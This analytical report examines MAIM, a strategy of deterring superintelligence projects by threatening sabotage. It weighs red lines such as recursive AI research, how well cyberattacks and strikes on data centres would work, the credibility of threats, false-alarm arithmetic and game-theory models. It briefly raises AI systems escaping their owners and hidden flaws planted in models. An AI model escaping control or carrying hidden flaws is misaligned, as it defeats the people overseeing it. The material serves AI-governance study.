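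A government could act sooner if it set the threshold at models capable of a recursion, whether or not anyone had started one. Abecassis doubts that this would work. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so the threshold would also cover many ordinary products. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government would be even less able to. Developers can also make a model much more capable after its initial training.

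He would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Factories and data centres take a long time to build, and the work is visible by satellite. A large construction site is also easier to point to in a warning than a change in how researchers use AI.

The main drawback of an early line is that it would block or delay other benefits of AI, because the same chips serve hospitals, schools and businesses. MAIM is meant to leave most commercial AI alone, and an early line would largely prevent that. It would also hinder some safety research. OpenAI hopes that automated research will help to keep AI under human control and strengthen defences against dangerous systems. Raj reports that about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. On that figure, a general halt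 would stop far more work on making AI stronger than on making it safer, though Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety work.

It is also late to set a low limit on campus size. About 350 campuses above 100 MW have been announced, so a government that chose 100 MW would find that its rival and its own companies had already planned or built many sites above the limit. States would have to shut down the ones already in use. A limit of 1,500 MW would spare every site now operating and stop only the next generation, but it might not prevent a recursion. Anthropic already runs its 30,000 agents on existing hardware, and nobody knows whether a recursion would need a site larger than today's.

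A narrower line would disrupt less research but may only move that research to other models. In August OpenAI restricted the use of Astra, its most capable model, to more secure research environments. During the following week, the computing power given to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. If a state banned a rival's most advanced model, the rival's researchers might similarly continue their work on slightly weaker models.

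### The numbers that treaties use

Arms-control agreements have often replaced a vague danger with a number. The table compares some of them with the lines proposed for AI.

| Agreement or proposal | Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | 150 kilotons | The explosive power of an underground nuclear test |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | 500 to 5,500 km | The range of the ground-launched missiles that it banned |
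| Iran nuclear agreement, 2015 | 3.67 per cent and 300 kg | The enrichment and stock of uranium |
| MIRI's draft AI agreement, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP and 16 H100s | The size of a training run and of an unmonitored group of chips |
| Recursion line under MAIM | No number | Fully autonomous AI research |

Even a precise limit needs some tolerance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Seismologists could only estimate the power of a test from a distance, and the United States later accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The two countries brought the treaty into force only in 1990, after negotiating better ways to measure the explosions.

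Uranium is the closest parallel to computing power, because the limit applies to an ingredient rather than the weapon. But training methods keep improving while the physics of uranium stays the same, so states would have to keep lowering a computing limit or, as in MIRI's draft, restrict research into better methods. A computing limit also has no natural value. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and the revoked American order required reports above 10^26. Both rules are much looser than MIRI's proposed ban, partly because they call for precautions or reports.

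A numerical limit makes a violation easy to identify, but it does not ensure a response. After the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, Iran exceeded the agreement's 3.67 per cent limit on uranium enrichment in 2019 and reached 20 and then 60 per cent in 2021. International inspectors reported each step, but Israel and the United States did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025.

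States could limit automation itself, perhaps by allowing no more than half of a laboratory's research to reach AL4. This would track the danger more closely than a limit on computing power, but the two governments would first have to agree on who rates the level of automation.

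## Whether sabotage would stop a project and whether the threat is believable

A government that has set a red line still needs a way to stop a rival that crosses it. MIRI's David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would be enough, because he expects it to slow an AI project rather than end it. That would be a serious weakness in a strategy of denial, since a threat of denial may not deter a rival unless it makes failure almost certain.

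### What the owner can recover

Developers measure a model's performance closely throughout training and regularly save copies of it. Abecassis thinks they would plausibly notice interference long before the end of the run and could go back to the last good copy. They would then lose the work done since that copy, plus the time spent finding the cause. For example, if staff notice the interference two weeks after it starts and spend another week investigating, a 90-day run finishes about three weeks late.

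The owner loses more if it can no longer tell whether the model is sound. Delaney says China might plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military work, and a decisive advantage would have to come from that work. A false claim would take China very little effort. But the United States could retrain the model under tighter security, so this too might only delay the project.

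An attack on the chips has to reach enough of them. Abecassis' comparison is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, which probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips come in different designs and belong to different companies, so an attack that works on some may not work on others, and owners who notice it can switch off the rest. If an attack disables a share x of the chips and the owner replaces none of them, the run takes

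1 ÷ (1 − x)

times as long. At 11 per cent, a six-month run takes about three weeks longer. To add another six months, the attacker would have to disable half the chips.

Better training methods also shorten the delay. If they become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a project that lost nine tenths of its chips and never replaced them could complete the same run after about two years. This estimate probably understates the damage, because researchers also need chips to develop better methods.

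Missiles could destroy whole buildings, but Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all, since only the largest sites can train a leading model quickly. However, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a site's owner could move the training elsewhere and rebuild what it lost. The owner would have to take the replacement chips from other work, so it could recover fastest if its government was willing to shut down ordinary AI services for the project.

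### How much hardening would help

Building underground would make a project much harder to destroy, but it would be slow. The first building at Horinger in Inner Mongolia took about 20 months from clearing the land to operation. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long, which here means between five and just over eight years. If builders started in December 2026, the site would open between late 2031 and 2035, too late for a government that expects the decisive contest before 2030.

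Spare capacity and the other kinds of resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend could be ready sooner. A state only has to keep the delay from sabotage tolerably short, and it could do that by storing copies of the model in several places and keeping enough chips in reserve.

In the tabletop exercises "Superintelligence Rising" and "AI 2027", players act out a contest over advanced AI. In the games Abecassis saw, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development. He calls this "obviously a limited sample". The results also depend on how effective the games' designers assume sabotage to be.

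### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have more experience of sabotaging nuclear programmes. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the raid pushed Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

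The effect of Stuxnet is disputed. Iran removed roughly 1,000 centrifuges from Natanz around the time of the attack, but it kept enriching uranium. According to a 2012 account in *The New York Times*, internal estimates in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years, though some experts were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the worm was neither very effective nor well timed, and that it may have left Iran better off.

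In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, including Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. In a leaked early assessment, American military intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon soon afterwards estimated one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm where its most highly enriched uranium was. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

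Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is reasonable, but it suggests that a government should expect to sabotage a project repeatedly. Scientists in both Iran and Iraq kept their knowledge after the attacks, and Iraq's programme, which had been open, continued in secret. An AI project could preserve even more, because its owner can copy the code and the model before an attack.

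However, a delay of one or two years that would only postpone an Iranian bomb could matter far more in AI. ChinaTalk put the American lead at only six or seven months, so an AI developer set back by a year or more might lose its lead.

### Data centres hit in war

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. AWS said the strikes had damaged the buildings' structure and disrupted their power (Fortune, 2026). CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the physical damage as moderate but the disruption as extensive, affecting services from banking to consumer apps.

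The damage lasted for months. Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one zone fails, but in April the Bahrain region lost a second zone and became unavailable. In a September status update, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, AWS said it could not restore access to the Bahrain facility or to one of its three zones in the Emirates. It planned to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

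Most of the work done there continued elsewhere. After the first strikes, AWS advised customers to leave, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the region failed. AWS said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*). Some data stored only in the damaged zones is lost. Amazon has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*), so it has plenty of money to build elsewhere.

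A few drones and missiles therefore put data centres out of action for more than six months, but most of their customers' work continued. A large AI project might be harder to move, because each of those customers needed only a small part of another region's capacity, while a developer that loses 100,000 chips has to find a similar number that are free and closely connected. Its saved copy of the model would survive, but the developer might wait months for somewhere to continue training.

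CSIS describes a strike on 11 March that hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for Iran's army and Revolutionary Guard, and disrupted their pay. A single strike can do a lot of harm when an important service depends on one building, so an AI developer that expects an attack has good reason to avoid relying on a single building.

### Whether delay is enough

The value of a delay depends on what the saboteur fears. If it fears that a rival will gain a monopoly, a six-month delay might give its own project time to catch up. If it fears that the rival will lose control of a superintelligence, the same delay only postpones the danger unless somebody uses the time to make the system safer or to negotiate.

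Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown, which would make the United States more willing to agree. But accepting those limits would mean giving up much of the chance to use the delay to overtake the United States.

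The threat of a delay can deter a project's owner only if sabotage is close to certain. Suppose a project costs 30 and a monopoly is worth 100. A monopoly that arrives six months late is still worth 90, but if the delay lets a rival catch up, the result is worth only 20. The table shows the owner's expected gain before subtracting the project's cost, first with the 40 per cent chance of detection and action used at the start of this report, then with certain sabotage.

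| What the delay does | 40 per cent chance of sabotage | Certain sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly arrives late | 96 | 90 |
| Rival catches up | 68 | 20 |

Only one of the four figures, 20, is less than the project's cost of 30. An owner that uses these figures therefore stops only if it is sure that someone will sabotage the project and that the delay will make it lose its lead.

Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion without a calculation. He doubts that the threat of delay would deter a determined state if the prize is world dominance. A threat strong enough to deter would probably have to include attacks on things unrelated to AI, which would turn a strategy of denial into the more dangerous one of punishment. He allows that governments are often risk-averse, and that a high chance of losing an enormous investment might stop one. But fear that a rival will get there first could have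 the opposite effect.

Sabotage may also come too late, because a state that already has superintelligence may be able to block an attack. A rival that starts with mild sabotage and waits to see the result might find that stronger attacks no longer work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even if the project continues, because it can slow the project and push its owner towards less dangerous methods. Steady sabotage could at least slow the project. If the project loses one week in every four, a year's work takes 16 months.

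The war in the Gulf offers some evidence that the fear of attack changes what people build. After the Iranian strikes, Reuters reported that the Emirates were revising plans for a major AI data-centre project and considering dispersed sites and underground, blast-resistant buildings. These changes would cost money that could otherwise buy chips, but they would also make the project harder to attack. Iraq likewise changed its methods after 1981, moving to a slower but secret programme. A threat that reshapes a project may therefore leave it less visible and better protected, whereas MAIM depends in the long run on projects that rivals can see and attack.

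### Whether a state would carry out the threat

The threat of even an effective attack will not deter a rival that believes nobody would dare to order it. Wildeford and Delaney call this the biggest problem with MAIM's threats, because the target can threaten to retaliate. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that a vague threat can deter. If they are right, those warnings may also deter China from the kind of attack that MAIM requires.

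The attacks that would cause the longest delays are also the least believable threats. Delaney's range runs from mild attacks such as cyberattacks, which states already carry out against each other, to a nuclear explosion high above the United States. He thinks the explosion could damage electronics across the country and set AI back by years, but it would also be an act of nuclear war.

Conventional missile strikes fall between the two, but Delaney notes that China seems to have no missile it could fire at the American mainland that the United States would know was not nuclear. China might have to rely on the United States waiting to see what landed before responding. He thinks strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

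Past attacks on nuclear programmes provide little evidence that a state would be willing to strike a nuclear power. Iraq had no bomb when Israel attacked it, and neither did Iran when Israel and the United States attacked it. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb, but decided against it. Iran hit the property of an American company in 2026, but the United States had already attacked Iran, so the strikes reveal little about whether a state would start a war over a data centre.

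A threat can also fail because the rival thinks it is a bluff. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not follow through on. Escalating gradually might show that China was serious.

One reader of his essay puts the chance that China would carry out the milder kinds of sabotage at about 95 per cent, but the chance of direct strikes at only about 20 per cent. The reader also doubts that the United States would escalate severely, since it could retaliate with its own cyberattacks. This would look much like the games Abecassis observed, with both sides doing covert damage and neither giving up. Such a threat is believable largely because it requires so little of the attacker, but for the same reason it may not change the rival's mind.

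### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has tried to quantify the whole argument. He considers a scenario in which the United States leads in AI and China might attack its projects, and he breaks MAIM into three claims.

1. China expects that if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will be almost totally disempowered. Either the Communist Party would lose power entirely, or China would cease to be a great power. Delaney puts this at about 70 per cent.
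2. If the first claim holds, China takes action against American projects. He counts this as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and gives it about 60 per cent.
3. If the first two hold, the United States backs down because it does not want to risk a world war. He gives this about 60 per cent as well.

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6), which Delaney describes as the chance that this dynamic slows AI development by at least six months.

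His definitions don't quite support that description. The second claim includes a six-month delay, so the chance of such a delay is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, whether or not the United States then backs down. The 25 per cent is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States also backs down. The calculation also leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters would most like, in which the United States expects sabotage and holds back before China attacks. Delaney recognises this possibility, but his second claim requires actual attacks.

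The second claim depends both on whether China would attack and on whether the attacks would work well enough. His 60 per cent could mean, for instance, an 80 per cent chance that China attacks and a 75 per cent chance that the attacks cause a six-month delay. A sceptic might conclude from the evidence on recovery that the chance of success is only 40 per cent, which would reduce the probability of the second claim to 32 per cent and the final result to about 13 per cent.

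Delaney describes the claims as "largely independent" and then multiplies the figures. The multiplication is valid without that assumption if each figure is conditional on the claims before it, as he defines them. Independence matters when someone changes only one figure. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so a change in the third figure should usually change the second. The table shows how much difference this makes. Every figure after the first row is invented for illustration.

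| Case | China fears disempowerment | Attacks cause a six-month delay | United States backs down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimate | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Sabotage works less well | 70% | 32% | 60% | 13% |
| United States is readier to back down | 70% | 60% | 80% | 34% |
| The same, and China is bolder as a result | 70% | 75% | 80% | 42% |
| United States commits to retaliation, and China is more cautious | 70% | 40% | 30% | 8% |

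Readers of the essay disagree about the first figure too. The reader who expects mild sabotage raises it to 90 per cent and the third to 70, which gives about 60 per cent overall, but considers the three claims highly correlated. This reader also argues that China might sabotage American projects just to keep up, even if it didn't fear disempowerment. Another reader thinks the essay's first figure of 70 per cent is far too high, because China's leaders would find the idea of superintelligence outlandish and their own technology companies would keep telling them that China was close behind.

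## Whether the threat prevents war or makes it likelier

Even if both governments believe a threat of sabotage, it could still start a war if one of them mistook a harmless project for a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM, "if carefully maintained", can discourage destabilizing projects and prevent escalation. They compare it to the Cold War, when the threat of nuclear force may have kept the superpowers from fighting. Several critics think the comparison fails and that MAIM would bring rivals closer to war.

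### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make a devastating counterattack almost certain in a nuclear war and so discourage anyone from starting one. They think MAIM lacks four of them and are unsure about the other three. The last column of the table covers whether each feature still matters when states use sabotage to stop a project rather than to answer an attack.

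| Feature | In nuclear deterrence | Under MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Does it matter for stopping a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear launch is unmistakable | Missing: AI development has no such event | Yes |
| Visible danger | Early warning shows missiles coming | Missing: a state may hide a project, or its rival may misjudge its power | Yes |
| Known attacker | The victim knows whom to hit | Missing: AI could imitate another country's methods | Only for avoiding retaliation against the wrong country |
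| Surviving forces | The victim can still strike back | Unclear: nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable | Much less, because the saboteur acts first |
| Reliable strike | The enemy cannot intercept it | Unclear: the owner may rebuild or move the project | Yes |
| Control of the weapon | A warhead does nothing by itself | Unclear: an AI system may escape its owner | Yes, as a reason for sabotage |
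| Shared understanding | Each side knows what an attack would bring | Missing: governments do not yet think in these terms | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this list applies the standards of retaliation to MAIM. They also say that nuclear deterrence has succeeded even when its assumptions did not fully hold. China, for example, tested its first bomb in 1964 and for years had only a small force that a surprise attack might have destroyed. In 1969 Soviet officials sounded out the Americans about a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

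The reply deals well with two of the seven features, surviving forces and a known attacker. But a state that acts before any harm occurs depends even more on a clear line and good visibility than one that responds to a missile launch. Identifying the attacker also becomes a problem again after sabotage. If Russia secretly damaged an American training run, Washington might blame China and retaliate against it.

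### What a secure second strike provided

Mazarr objects that MAIM makes striking first a normal policy. He bases this on the Cold War's "secure second strike", each superpower's ability to retaliate after an attack. Both superpowers experimented with weapons and doctrines for striking first, but he argues that their leaders always recognised that a large nuclear strike would be futile.

A secure second strike also gives leaders time to check a warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence may believe that if it waits to check, it will lose the chance to act.

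Strategists distinguish a pre-emptive attack, on an enemy who is about to strike, from a preventive one, on a rival who is expected to become stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM pre-emption, but most maiming attacks would be preventive, since the target would be building an AI system rather than preparing to attack.

This difference weakens part of Mazarr's objection. The most dangerous nuclear crisis is one in which each side can disarm the other by firing first, so both rush to fire. A maiming attack doesn't disarm its victim, because a country that loses its largest data centre keeps its missiles and probably most of its ability to sabotage the attacker in return. So neither country has to sabotage the other first merely to avoid being the victim, unless its own cyberattacks depend on AI running in the threatened data centres.

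States still face pressure to act before a rival becomes too strong. The victim's surviving weapons may discourage an attack, which makes MAIM's threat less believable, but if an attack happens anyway, those weapons could also turn it into a war.

### The argument that MAIM creates a hair trigger

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published the month MAIM appeared, and Mazarr has since restated their argument. They argued that neither country would know when its rival's project had become critical, so each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it saw. Since a finished superintelligence might block any attack, each would also have to attack early, on uncertain evidence. They warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

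Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they did to Arnold, that the danger comes from the race itself. They think MAIM would reduce that danger by giving states an agreed escalation ladder and a reason to talk about what they would not tolerate.

They also reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that the threat is "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the country that seeks total dominance is coercing the others, and sabotage is self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney note, however, that governments currently regard AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. A government that thinks its companies are developing an ordinary product would see sabotage as an unprovoked attack, and might retaliate.

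Domestic politics could also lead the United States to make the wrong decision about a settlement. Wildeford and Delaney expect that an American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat might look weak, and so might refuse a settlement that was in the country's interest. They add that anti-war feeling could instead push the country into a settlement it should refuse.

Mueller's later work partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy starts from a similar view, that the race itself is dangerous. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller also argues that fear of a disarming attack could lead a state to strike even if such an attack were technically impossible. In the same collection, Brundage writes that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Both dangers could arise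 even if no one had adopted MAIM.

The two camps disagree about how much a declared policy of sabotage would add to the risk of war. A government with such a policy would probably put more of its hackers inside a rival's networks, where the rival might discover them. The rival would also have more reason to suspect an attack whenever something broke, and hardware fails every day in a very large data centre.

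MAIM might do harm even if it succeeded in slowing AI development. Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable, because states would spend less time guessing how far their rivals had got. If she is right, sabotage would prolong the most dangerous period. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. In his view, a slower race would be worth some extra uncertainty.

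### How a false alarm leads to an attack

A simple calculation shows how bad information and a readiness to attack can combine. Suppose a government attacks whenever it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that its rival has a forbidden project. Before any warning, it puts the chance at 10 per cent. Its intelligence agencies raise an alarm in 80 per cent of cases where a forbidden project exists, but also in 20 per cent of cases where none does.

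Imagine 1,000 governments in the rival's position. About 100 would have a forbidden project, and 80 of these would cause an alarm. The other 900 would be innocent, but 180 of them would cause an alarm too. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore

80 ÷ (80 + 180) = 31 per cent

which is enough for an attack. If inspections reduced the rate of false alarms to 2 per cent, only 18 innocent governments would cause one, and an alarm would be correct 82 per cent of the time.

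| | Espionage alone | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of a forbidden project after an alarm | 31% | 82% |
| Chance of a forbidden project without an alarm | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Chance of attacking an innocent rival in one assessment | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of attacking it at least once in ten | 89% | 18% |

The last row assumes that errors in the ten assessments are independent. The long-run figure would be lower if the same mistake recurred across assessments, or if the government learned from its first wrong attack.

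With espionage alone, whether the government attacks depends heavily on how suspicious it was to begin with. If its initial estimate is 7 per cent, an alarm raises it to 23 per cent and the government holds back. If it is 8 per cent, an alarm raises it to 26 per cent and the government attacks. A hostile speech or a broken trade agreement could add that one percentage point without any change in the rival's AI projects, which is the hair trigger that Rehman and colleagues fear.

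If the government waited for a second, independent source to raise an alarm before attacking, it would attack 4 per cent of innocent rivals instead of 20. After two alarms, the chance that the rival had a forbidden project would be 64 per cent. But the government would also catch only 64 per cent of real projects instead of 80, and the second alarm might come too late.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a country that expects to be attacked whatever it does has little reason to hold back. With espionage alone, a rival that gives up its project lowers its risk of attack from 80 to 20 per cent. With inspections, it lowers the risk to 2 per cent, so it has a stronger reason to comply.

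Less drastic attacks need less evidence. On the earlier figures, quiet interference is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 2 per cent. If every forbidden project ended in disaster, the chance would be above 2 per cent in both columns of the table even without an alarm. The government would therefore interfere all the time, much as players did in the games Abecassis watched. Inspections would end this constant interference only if they also missed fewer real projects. If they caught 90 per cent of them, the chance of disaster without an alarm would fall to 1.1 per cent.

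MAIM's supporters and critics can use the same calculation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to lead to talks and inspections, which would reduce false alarms. The critics fear that it would make sabotage seem normal, so that governments would act on weaker evidence. An alarm that raised a government's estimate to 31 per cent would not lead to an attack if the government required a 50 per cent chance, but it could if MAIM had lowered that threshold to 31 per cent or less.

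### If only missiles can stop a project

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the milder forms of sabotage may stop working. As AI projects become more valuable, governments and companies will protect them better. Developers may use many AI systems to find and fix security flaws, and better surveillance may make saboteurs easier to detect. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer succeed, a government that wants to enforce MAIM can threaten only missile strikes.

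In their example of how this could go wrong, a country starts hiding its AI work, which leads its rival to believe mistakenly that a certain data centre is training the most advanced system yet. The rival fires missiles at the data centre to keep its threat credible, and risks a nuclear response.

This could happen even if the balance changes for only one country. If that country can no longer do serious damage by other means, it may see no alternative to missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that few cyberattacks have had a very large effect, even in recent wars involving leading cyber powers. They acknowledge that AI might help attackers more than defenders, in which case cyber sabotage would remain possible.

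The calculation above gives some reason to think that a government left only with missiles would attack less often, and so might make fewer mistaken attacks, though each would be far more dangerous. The threshold for a missile strike was 40 per cent, so an alarm that raises the chance to 31 per cent would not justify one. But if the government thought the harm was twice as great, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent and the same alarm would justify a strike.

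Deterrence also depends on everyone involved understanding it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that MAIM can work only if governments already believe in it, and they recall a worry from the nuclear age that somebody always misses the message. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace while both governments were trying to avoid a clash. In an AI crisis, a cyber unit might continue an operation after its leaders had agreed to stop.

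States would also have to keep revising the arrangement because AI keeps changing. Barnett and Scher think a standoff based on sabotage is stable only while states can see each other's projects well and disrupt them easily. They consider both conditions likely today, when leading models need many thousands of advanced chips, but they say neither is easy to predict.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence. It could give researchers more time to work on safety, though it might also encourage states to build AI systems that seek power over their rivals. They think a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say whether a race or deterrence would raise it more.

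### What formal models add

In 1995 James Fearon published what became a standard explanation of preventive war. A rising state may promise to treat a weaker one well, but once it is strong it has little reason to keep the promise, so the weaker state may prefer to fight now. In a simplified version, let p1 be the rising state's chance of winning a war today and p2 its chance once it is stronger. Let c1 and c2 be what a war would cost each side, as shares of whatever they are fighting over. Even the best deal that the rising state would later honour is worse for its rival than fighting now when

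p2 − p1 > c1 + c2

If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50 to 95 per cent, and each side would lose 15 per cent of what is at stake by fighting, the 45-point shift exceeds their combined loss of 30 points, so the rival fights. If the shift instead comes in ten steps of 4.5 points, no single step is large enough to make the rival fight, and the two can strike a new bargain after each. This supports Mazarr's view that gradual progress is safer. It also fits Delaney's observation that the gap in capabilities matters, and that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not automatically make a country supreme.

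If each side in a nuclear war would lose as much as the entire stake is worth, their combined losses would be 200 per cent of the stake's value, and no shift in power could be that large. On these assumptions, two nuclear states would not deliberately start an all-out war over AI. They might still try limited sabotage, believing it would stay limited.

Fearon's model takes the shift in power as given, but a state can choose whether to build superintelligence. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added this choice in 2014. They found that if a state's rivals can see everything it builds, the threat of preventive war deters any programme large enough to justify one, and peace holds. If the state can build in secret, it may try to finish before anyone notices. Its rivals may then attack without conclusive evidence, and sometimes hit a state that was building nothing. Their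 example was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Their result favours Hendrycks when rivals can see AI projects, and Rehman and colleagues when they can't.

Other models describe the race itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and the payoff when both race to 1, to account for the risks and for doubts about whether the winner could dominate. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in the revised game, a state still does better by racing if its rival races, and no worse if its rival holds back, so the change helps only if each state expects the other to hold back.

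A threat of sabotage can be added to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's original payoffs. If it lowers a racing state's expected payoff by more than 1, neither state gains by racing while the other holds back. If it lowers that payoff by more than 2, each state does better to hold back whatever the other does. Between 1 and 2, the game is a Stag Hunt, and each state needs to trust that the other will hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of their payoffs matters, so these amounts are illustrative.

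RAND has published a mathematical model of whether states should speed up AGI development. Each state weighs the benefits of being first against the risks, which include a great-power crisis that turns into a war. According to RAND's newsletter, the United States and China could end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma, or could find room to cooperate if they decided that the risks outweighed the advantage of being first. States in the model choose how fast to develop AGI, so it helps to explain why they race, but not when one would attack.

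In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate as the race continues, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. He finds that these shared risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Some evidence suggests that a race can lead to attacks without any policy of sabotage. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that academics have run since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives competing to develop advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that governments that fell behind in the game sometimes resorted to military action. The article appeared on 3 March 2025, two days before Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal, so the players cannot have got the idea from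 that proposal.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised on an AI crisis in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This also suggests that the race, or at least what people believe about it, encourages aggressive responses.

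Neither exercise shows whether MAIM would make war more or less likely. To find out, researchers could give many teams the same crisis and randomly vary the policy. Some teams would start with no policy on sabotage, others with a declared threat and an agreed escalation ladder, and others with a promise not to attack. The rival would have a forbidden project in some games and not in others. The researchers could then record how often teams attacked and how sure they were when they did.

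If teams attacked innocent rivals equally often under every policy, Hendrycks and Khoja would be right that the race is to blame. If teams with a declared threat attacked on weaker evidence, that would support Rehman and colleagues. Because players do not face the consequences of a real war, the differences between policies would be more informative than the number of attacks.

The behavior of real governments will also provide evidence, though much of it will be secret. It would be worrying if a declared policy of sabotage led a government to let lower-ranking officials approve attacks, or led its rival to blame foreign saboteurs for ordinary breakdowns. It would be reassuring if the two governments began to warn each other about large projects and ask for explanations before acting.

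Israel's experience partly tests whether a declared policy works. After bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced that Israel would not allow its enemies to develop weapons of mass destruction. This threat did not stop Syria from constructing a building that international inspectors later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Israel destroyed it in 2007 and kept quiet about the raid for more than ten years. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not retaliate. Israel's secrecy may have made it easier for Syria's government not to respond, but Syria was also much weaker than Israel and had no nuclear weapons.

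## Whether deterrence replaces treaties or leads to them

Even a government that relies on sabotage has a reason to want inspections, because they make false alarms rarer. Writers on MAIM disagree about whether threatening sabotage would help a government get inspections, and the original paper gives two different answers.

At one point Hendrycks and colleagues present deterrence as a substitute for a treaty. They write that fear of sabotage stabilises the contest "without lengthy treaty negotiations" and that states need only recognise the situation they are in. Soon afterwards they present it as a route to an agreement, because the threat gives states "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals". Hendrycks and Khoja develop this second view, calling deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation" and doubting that wary rivals would accept a halt unless they could detect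 and stop violations.

The two claims are compatible if they describe different stages, with a standoff first and inspections later. The paper supports this reading, since it says the standoff should not last for decades. But the first claim weakens the second, because if the standoff works well without inspections, neither state gains much by opening its data centres.

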